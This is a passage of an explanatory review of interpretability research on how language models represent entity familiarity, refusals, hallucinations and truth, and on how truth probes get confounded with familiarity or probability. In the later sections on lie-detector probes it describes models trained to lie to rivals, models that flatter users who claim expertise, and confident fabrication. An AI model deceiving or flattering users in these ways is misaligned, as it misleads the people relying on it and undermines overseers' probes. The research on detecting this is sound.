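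$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here *x* is the hidden state, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how active feature *j* is, *d<sub>j</sub>* is its direction and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the hidden state inaccurately and for using many features at once, which favours a few reusable features.

Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, so a label such as "known person" is an interpretation. A probe, by contrast, starts from categories that the researcher has already chosen. To test whether a feature affects what the model does, researchers can steer the model by adding some multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state:

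$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j$$

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

*Do I Know This Entity?* searched for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. It tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the attributes of basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the study discarded names in between. The paper acknowledges that a model could guess some attributes of a name it doesn't know, or know a name but fail on the attributes tested.

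They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The separation score was the difference between the two rates, so a feature active for 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, because a feature that separated known from unknown names only for basketball players might be responding to something about sport. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens from ordinary text.

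The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for Michael Jordan, LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", a player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The misspelling suggests that the second feature may respond to unfamiliar wording as well as missing knowledge, since a model given "Joordan" could still have plenty of facts about the basketball player.

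In the main steering test, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused to answer some of them. When they added the direction of the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, who doesn't exist. In another example, adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse a question about a famous player.

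These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added direction was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the experiment shows that the direction can produce these effects, but not how much it normally contributes to them.

The researchers used autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training taught it to decline questions. The features they found still affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training probably linked refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

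The signal may also affect recall. Some attention heads carry a person's attributes from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this weight even for known names, which could make stored facts harder to retrieve.

A feature for known names does little to predict whether a particular answer will be right. In a separate search, the researchers found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

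### A signal that follows popularity

In the Gemma 2 experiments, a name was "known" if the model answered questions about it accurately, so the features could track knowledge, familiarity or both. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) instead used popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The study covers twelve models and 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities across ten levels of popularity, plus 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained probes on hidden states at the last token of a question to distinguish the most popular names from invented ones.

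In the largest model from each of the four families, the probes separated real names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters in the names reached an AUC of 0.79, so part of the result may be due to slightly odd spellings in the invented names.

In the models trained heavily on Polish text, the probes' scores also rose with popularity, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the other models, the correlation was never above 0.11. In two comparisons that held the architecture constant, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on, though the extra text presumably also taught the models more facts about the same people.

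Qwen3-14B comes closest to familiarity without knowledge. Its probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.86, but the model never declined to answer and was usually right about only 7 of 240 real names.

The largest models from two other families also never refused, in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma 4 12B ever refused, so Brzezinka used it for a steering experiment. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 84 obscure or invented athletes from the average for 42 well-known ones. Pushing the model's hidden states away from familiarity raised its refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards familiarity lowered its refusals about the obscure or invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal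 and often garbled the text.

The largest push was about 39% as long as the hidden state, much weaker than in the Gemma 2 experiments, although Brzezinka applied it at every token. But Brzezinka used the same athletes to build the direction and to test it, and the direction may combine familiarity with related properties, such as whether a name looks real. As Brzezinka points out, the experiment also doesn't show that the model normally uses this signal to decide whether to answer.

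Familiarity can't be the only influence on refusals. Gemma 4 refused to answer between 52% and 64% of questions about real people, depending on the person's profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities, which suggests a general tendency to refuse biographical questions.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

The steering experiments show that a familiarity signal can control refusals, but not how it does so. Anthropic studied the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model processes a prompt.

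Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation format, the model continued with "pickleball", a reasonable prediction because some sport has to come next. When asked about Batkin in a conversation, the model declined to answer. The conversation format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

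To study a natural misfire of this circuit, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

Karpathy's name activated several of the same known-name and known-answer features as Jordan's name, though more weakly. These features suppressed the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, so the model didn't refuse. Instead, it gave the title of a landmark deep learning paper, a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher. When the researchers turned down the known-name and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. Batson's name activated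 none of the known-answer features, and turning on the known-answer features made the model invent a paper for him as well.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The Karpathy answer is a single case, so it can't show how many of the model's false answers arise this way.

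### Where the parallel with false fame holds and where it stops

The students in Jacoby and colleagues' experiment called Sebastian Weisdorf famous because his name was familiar and they didn't remember reading it a few minutes earlier. Claude's answer about Karpathy has a similar structure. The name is familiar, and the model answers as if it had the information it needs, which familiarity doesn't guarantee. In both cases, making the name more or less familiar can change the answer without adding any relevant fact.

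But the students were wrong about why the name was familiar, and remembering the list would have corrected them. Karpathy's name is familiar to the model because he is well known, and recalling where the name appeared in training would not reveal that someone else wrote the paper. The model's mistake is closer to the one that Speckmann and Unkelbach found, in which people who had just read a trivia statement thought they had known the answer all along.

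The safeguard also works differently in students and in Claude. A student has to retrieve a specific memory to reject a name, and distraction makes this harder. Claude refuses by default, and the more familiar a name is, the more it suppresses that refusal.

Karpathy's familiar name made the model more willing to answer in this experiment. It did not test whether familiarity makes a statement seem true, because nobody had repeated the claim that Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper.

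### Models that start towards an answer

Work on other models seems to contradict the idea that refusal comes first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The test questions had no definite answer, or came with passages that lacked the necessary information, and the researchers mixed them with answerable ones. Just before each model began to reply, they compared its score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin something like "I don't know":

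$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model's logit for the answering token was 3.25 higher than for the abstaining token, which made answering about 26 times as probable. In 97.6% of cases, the models went on to answer if the answering token had the higher logit and to abstain if the abstaining token did.

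Each attention head and each of the other processing blocks contributes to this difference. The contributions that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Even when a model eventually abstained, the running total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers and swung back only near the end. When a model wrongly answered, the late correction was too small. Strengthening the parts that favoured abstaining, by up to three times, reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%.

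Both accounts could be right. Anthropic found that a conversation activates refusal features unless something suppresses them, while Nguyen and colleagues measured when each part of a model affects its output. A refusal that is active by default could still affect the output late. The ten models did not include Claude, and the questions also differed. A question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar, so these cases are more like the Karpathy example than the Batkin one. But the researchers didn't measure familiarity, so it is unclear whether familiar names caused the early movement towards an answer.

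### Wrong answers that look like recall

An invented answer about an unknown person has little to do with that person, whereas a wrong answer about a famous one may draw on real associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears alongside Chicago. (The paper's example of a correct use of this link, that Obama studied in Chicago, looks like the same kind of error. He taught law there, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

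To separate two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

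Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. They made up about 1% of LLaMA's errors on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 29% on the most-viewed.

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The hidden states at the subject's name were about equally large for both, and slightly smaller for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the hidden states from which LLaMA predicts its answer had spread apart, with an average similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors. Those for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, perhaps because they reflected the sentence template more than the person.

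Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different measurements could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUCs:

| Measurement | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
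| Hidden states at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An answer's probability, a proxy for its fluency, identified unassociated errors well but was useless for associated ones, because the models gave them about the same probability as correct answers. If a person's sense of ease worked this way, it would expose wild guesses but not mistakes based on familiar associations.

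The same difference appeared when the researchers trained LLaMA to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Some of the overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated when the answer relied heavily on the name, as correct answers tend to, so associated errors and correct answers were likely to resemble each other in related ways. They accept this for attention, but argue that experiments on the hidden states provide independent support. The overlap is also incomplete, since 0.69 is better than chance. They didn't count how often each wrong answer appeared near the subject's name in the training data, so their method shows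 that an answer depended on the name, but not that frequent pairing caused the mistake.

### Knowledge and certainty

The test with blocked attention doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may not have stored the fact that he was born in Honolulu, or may have stored it but failed to use it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one.

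The researchers asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trivia question six times. A model counted as knowing the answer if it was right all six times, and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. They then asked the known questions again with different introductions, such as an instruction to be accurate or a story about a student who only needs to pass a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama had said that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

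To check their sorting of questions into known and unknown, they steered the models' hidden states towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the sorting, though most errors of both kinds remained.

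Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. One measure was the probability of the answer's first token, so in some of these errors the model gave a fluent wrong answer in place of a right one it could have given. The same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under different introductions, so the errors weren't random. Methods that have the model decline to answer when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much less well on high-certainty errors.

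The models' knowledge was perhaps less reliable than six correct answers suggest, because all six came from the same prompt format, with three worked examples, while the later prompts had only one. A model that fails to recall the polar bear fact when the prompt's introduction changes only partly knows it.

A model that had thoroughly learned a popular misconception would give the wrong answer all six times, so Simhi and colleagues would classify its error as a lack of knowledge. They mention memorised false information as one possible source of confident errors of this kind, but their detailed analysis of certainty covers only errors on questions the model can answer correctly. That analysis is therefore better evidence about a model that fails to use what it knows, like the person who can name the kilt, than about a model that has learned a common falsehood.

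### Features that favour particular wrong answers

Sparse features can also show which wrong answer a model is favoring. Chen and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that raise the score of a wrong answer relative to the right one. They multiplied each feature's activity by the difference between its direct effects on the two scores, and kept the 100 features from layers 23 to 35 with the largest products. A simple classifier using these features distinguished false answers from true ones with an AUC of 0.93 on questions like those it was trained on, and 0.80 on a different set of trivia questions.

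Some features seem to correspond to specific mistakes. The examples that most strongly activated one feature all gave the year as 1993. Another feature was associated with confusing Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and a third with swapping Tolkien for Rowling or Steve Jobs for Bill Gates.

These swaps resemble the association between Obama and Chicago, because people often write about both members of each pair together. But Chen and colleagues chose the features because they favoured answers already known to be wrong, so the features should be expected to accompany errors. They did not test whether turning the features off corrected the model's answers. The main results cover one model and a test set of 360 examples, and the paper reports the accuracy on that set as 82.8% in one place and 85.6% in another. To connect the swaps to familiarity, researchers could check whether the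 wrong name is usually more common in the training data than the correct one.

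## Can a probe tell truth from familiarity?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have found a model's representation of familiarity rather than truth, because true statements are usually more common in training data. To tell which, researchers have to test the probe on true statements that are unfamiliar and false ones that are familiar. They take truth labels from reference works and estimate familiarity from a text's log-probability, the popularity of the names in it, or whether those names are real or invented. None of these estimates is based on a count of how often a claim appeared in training.

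### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit linear probes, which score a hidden state by a weighted sum of its numbers, with the standard method, logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the end of the statement, *μ* is the average hidden state of the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. The function *σ* turns any score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training the probe means searching for the weights that make the training labels most probable. These weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, often called a truth direction.

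Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler method that needs no search. They subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(h-\mu)\big)$$

When the test statements resemble the training statements, the probe uses *Σ*⁻¹*θ* instead of *θ*, where *Σ* is the covariance of the hidden states within the true and false groups. This gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot for reasons other than truth.

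### How familiarity can pass for truth

Suppose the training set has 1,000 true statements, of which 900 are familiar, and 1,000 false ones, of which 100 are familiar. A probe that ignores truth and calls every familiar statement true will be right about 900 true statements and 900 false ones, which is 90% of the total. Its accuracy on other test sets depends entirely on their mix:

| Test set | Accuracy of a probe that reads only familiarity |
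|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% |
| Equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar truths and falsehoods | 50% |
| Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths only | 0% |

A high score on new statements from the same source as the probe's training data is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

The same failure can occur when a model does represent truth. For example, truth might move a hidden state by 1 unit along one axis (up for true, down for false), while familiarity moves it by 2 units along a perpendicular axis. With the same training set, the average true statement is at (1, 1.6) and the average false one at (−1, −1.6), so the difference of means is (2, 3.2). A familiar falsehood, at (−1, 2), scores −2 from truth and 6.4 from familiarity. The total is 4.4, so the probe classifies it as true, even though the truth axis alone would separate true and false statements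 perfectly.

Logistic regression would find the truth axis in this tidy example. Other directions also classify every training statement correctly, but it picks the direction with the widest gap between true and false statements. Real hidden states are noisier, and if familiarity helps predict the labels, logistic regression will use it too. Balancing the training data solves the problem for the difference of means. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are familiar, both averages have a familiarity coordinate of 0, and the difference becomes (2, 0).

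### A design that separates the two signals

The remedy is to cross truth with familiarity, so that the data includes all four combinations. Statements about capital cities could supply them:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Paris is the capital of France | Sydney is the capital of Australia |
| Unfamiliar | Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau | Ngerulmud is the capital of Tuvalu |

Experimenters would need to check that the model can answer the underlying questions, since a probe can't find knowledge the model lacks. They should also vary the familiarity of names and claims separately, because the unfamiliar statements above contain both rarer names and rarer claims. With a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2, they could count how often each claim appears in it.

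Log-probability needs its own control. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple regression can recover much of a text's log-probability from hidden states, so a truth probe has access to it. Researchers can choose true and false statements with matching log-probabilities, or estimate how much each property contributes to the probe's score *s*:

$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_T T_i+\beta_F F_i+\beta_L\log P_i+\varepsilon_i$$

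*T* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, *F* is a measure of familiarity, and *β<sub>T</sub>* is the effect of truth when familiarity and log-probability are held constant. The estimate of *β<sub>T</sub>* is imprecise when truth is highly correlated with the other predictors. If truth and log-probability have a correlation of 0.95 and are the only two predictors, the variance of the estimate is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Controlling for log-probability may also remove part of the effect researchers are looking for, since having learned a fact is one reason a model gives it a high probability.

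*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a similar design for grammar. It compares a probe trained on ordinary sentences with one trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the ordinary probe relies on probability, training on data that reverses the usual link between probability and grammaticality should ruin accuracy on new sentences.

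A truth probe should also work on negations and on topics absent from its training data. Negation is a useful test because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves its names and subject unchanged.

The last step is to change each signal and measure the effect on the other. Pushing a hidden state along the truth direction should change the model's true/false answers but not a familiarity probe's score, and pushing it along the familiarity direction should change the score but not the answers. If the two directions have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of 5 units along one also moves the hidden state 3 units along the other, which an experiment would miss if it measured only the intended effect.

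### Early tests against word frequency and probable text

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained one of the first truth classifiers on hidden states, using a small neural network rather than a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tried five layers in each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, and trained each classifier on five topics before testing it on another. Testing on a new topic rules out a classifier that has only learned facts about one subject.

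Azaria and Mitchell also compared their classifier with the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Probability was related to truth, but also to a sentence's length and the frequency of its words, which is a good reason not to use raw probability as a truth detector. The same factors may have influenced the classifier, because hidden states also carry information about how common words are.

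Marks and Tegmark tested for this kind of shortcut more directly. They built 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on this set learns to detect probable text, and truth can't help it. They also used negated statements, for which truth and probability tend to disagree. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlations between truth and log-probability in that model were:

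| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 |
| Cities and countries, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 |
| Spanish words and their meanings, negated | −0.89 |

The probable-text probe did well on the statements about Spanish words but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability disagreed. Truth probes could do much better. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, those trained only on number comparisons, such as whether 61 is larger than 74, classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly, so they were detecting something other than how probable the text was.

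Negated sentences help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks probability, but they are much less useful for ruling out familiarity. "Paris is not in France" ends in a predictable word, but hardly anyone writes it, so a probe could reject it for being unfamiliar rather than false.

Marks and Tegmark also found that probable text can affect a model's judgement of truth. They added directions to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states while it labelled Spanish translations as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and the one from probable and improbable text, which contained no facts, scored 0.70.

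This is one of the closest parallels to the illusory truth effect inside a model, because pushing the model towards "probable" made it treat false statements as true. But the probable-text direction from logistic regression scored only 0.05, so the result depends heavily on how researchers calculate the direction. Marks and Tegmark also tested the push on translations, where truth and probability are almost the same thing, and they could not explain why it worked so well.

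### Negations and new kinds of truth

Several researchers found that truth probes fail on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues showed that the failure depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false negation above the true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked the negated statements correctly.

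A probe that detects whether a city and a country are closely associated would produce this reversal. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as one of the features that probes might detect instead of truth.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, about 38% lay along the direction that reverses and 10% along the one that doesn't. The shares were roughly equal at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse dominated in later layers. So a model may form an association first and combine it with the word "not" in later layers, in which case a probe fitted at too early a layer would pick up only the association.

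How far a probe transfers also depends on the kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But their AUCs were only about 0.55 on answers the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did no better when the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that true statements were the unexpected ones.

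A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, so some direction tracks truth across these cases, even though training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it. However, Ying and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved the answers. The direction that best predicts truth across all cases may therefore have little influence on what the model says.

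### When two labels agree on all the training data

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why a probe's training labels may not determine what it measures. In the experiment, a prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either, and more conversations of the same kind would not show which. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

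When the model talks to a rival, the two labels are always opposites. If *A* is the probe's AUC there as a detector of the true value, its AUC as a detector of the prescribed answer must be:

$$A_{\text{answer}}=1-A_{\text{truth}}$$

Training had rewarded one version of Gemma 2 9B for lying to rivals. For this model, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about the true value despite the first probe's low score.

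Two probes that look equally good in training can give opposite answers elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to a new prompt and one fitted to a standard prompt were both perfect on conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

The experiment has limits. The mixed probe had about twice as much training data, as well as more varied data, and because the prompt stated the secret, the probe may have picked up a copy of it rather than a judgement about truth. But the problem with the labels doesn't depend on those details, and it also applies to familiarity. If every true training statement is familiar and every false one is unfamiliar, the two labels are identical. With the 90/10 mix, they differ on only one statement in ten.

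von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deliberately made truth disagree with three properties that probes might confuse with it. To make false answers likely, they showed a model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they described someone who privately believes a falsehood. And to separate truth from obedience, they asked for an answer in square brackets, then put the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

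They also had the model play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and placed true and false answers after the same character description. The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe's training data | Truth against likelihood | Truth against character's belief | Truth against obedience | True and false answers in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
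| Simple facts, chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| New probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The new probe was trained on the simple facts in chat format, plus questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. On those questions, the model gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability. This training set is similar to the balanced one in the worked example, with log-probability in place of familiarity.

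Both older probes trained on simple facts already passed the likelihood test, which supports Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that truth probes don't just measure probability. But the false answers were likely because the prompt rewarded them, not because the model had met them often in training, and the facts were elementary. The new probe's perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove these particular confusions. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUC of only 0.17 on answers given in character, so there must be other confusions the tests don't cover.

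### Statements a model cannot know

Most truth probes have only two possible answers, true and false, which is a problem when the model has no information about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with a procedure for expressing uncertainty.

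Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method uses every token and has a third category, "neither". It did better, including on topics absent from its training data. They also tested whether the truth direction affects the model by pushing hidden states both ways along it and comparing the effect on the correct next words with the effect on random words of the same length. For example, if reversing the push changes the log-probability of the correct words by 1.4 and of the random words by 0.9, only the remaining 0.5 is specific to the correct answer. On a standardised version of this measure, their direction scored 0.44 and the difference of means scored 0.16.

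This is a useful control for side effects, but it doesn't show whether the direction also encodes familiarity. The "neither" statements are all about unfamiliar names, so a probe could identify them from the kind of known-entity signal found in Gemma 2 rather than from a third state between true and false.

Familiarity might also explain part of why Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the probe directions for truth and falsehood are not exact opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else, and they conclude from the result that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But suppose that a model does represent them symmetrically, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1), where the second number is familiarity. With equal numbers of each,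 the difference of means is (1.5, 1) for "true" against the rest and (−1.5, 1) for "false" against the rest. Their cosine similarity is about −0.38 instead of −1, because both directions point partly towards familiar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different kind of probe, but the same thing could happen with theirs.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added familiar fiction to this material, such as statements about Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. Across 21 models, they placed 100 fictional or invented statements in a prompt and then asked whether a true statement was correct. When the prompt contained invented statements about cities, the models stopped accepting a median of just over 50% of the true statements they had accepted before, compared with 27% when it contained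 fictional ones.

Unfamiliar text therefore disturbed the models' judgements more, though this may be because a page of invented names makes a prompt look unreliable. The experiment varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the statement the model had to judge. When Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from token probabilities, true statements also scored higher than false ones, so familiarity remains the main confound. They acknowledge that their controls can't fully isolate it.

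### Signals of confidence that come apart

If a model had a single internal belief about an answer, different measures of its confidence should rise and fall together. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this by tracking four measures through short conversations: the model's stated confidence, the average probability of its answer's tokens, the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its own answer, and the score of a probe. Tran trained the probe to predict whether first answers were correct, then left it unchanged for later ones.

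In Qwen2.5-7B, the measures changed in different ways during the same conversations. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when the answers were no less accurate. Token probability often rose, apparently because the model was repeating itself. The probability of "true" hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer.

The probe's score rose when the model corrected a wrong answer, but also when the model repeated one. The score rose for 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong twice. Tran concludes that the probe tracked whether an answer persisted rather than whether it was true. This looks a little like people rating a statement as truer the second time they read it, since the model had repeated its answer without gaining any evidence for it.

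The result may be specific to a few models. It held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and there was some support for it in Llama 3 8B after Tran cleaned that model's answers. Four other models did not show it reliably on new questions. Tran didn't change the probe's direction to see whether the answers changed, so the finding is only a correlation.

A similar problem affects methods that use a model's confidence to detect errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several and found that they were better at showing whether an answer stays the same when the prompt changes than whether it is correct. So they will tend to miss a popular falsehood that a model repeats under every prompt.

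### How much of the crossed design exists

Nobody appears to have run the full crossed design, although the literature is growing fast and we could easily have missed one. Cheang and colleagues come closest. Their probes detected errors about unfamiliar subjects far better than errors based on familiar associations, as we would expect if the probes mostly measured familiarity. When they mixed both kinds of error in the training data, the AUC for detecting errors about unfamiliar subjects fell from about 0.9 to 0.8.

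Their experiment didn't include unfamiliar truths, so we can't tell whether the probes would reject a correct answer just because its subject is obscure. Such examples are hard to collect because LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly for only 5% of the least-viewed subjects, compared with 52% of the most-viewed ones. Researchers would have to screen many obscure facts to find enough that the model answers correctly.

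Familiar falsehoods are much easier to find. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named someone or something more popular than the correct answer. A probe that detects familiarity rather than truth would therefore misclassify many ordinary errors as true.

Researchers can partly control for familiarity by comparing answers to the same question, which keeps the subject equally familiar. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simpler predictors early in a model's reasoning. After accounting for question difficulty, it found that hidden states added little to predictions across questions but could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This suggests that probes can detect more than question difficulty, though the wrong answer may still be less familiar than the right one.

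Experiments on directions have tested only parts of the last step. Marks and Tegmark changed truth and probability directions and measured true/false answers, while Brzezinka changed a familiarity direction and measured refusals. Neither checked whether changing one signal affected the other. But Brzezinka found that familiarity scores helped predict wrong answers even after accounting for a subject's popularity and category, so familiarity and knowledge overlap inside the model in ways that page views don't capture.

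### Truth or common belief?

Even a probe that ignores a statement's wording might be detecting whether most people believe the statement rather than whether it is true. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this objection, and Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments can't rule it out. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements so that the models would have learned which were true. For such statements, the labels "true" and "commonly believed" almost always match, which is the ambiguity Jayabahu describes.

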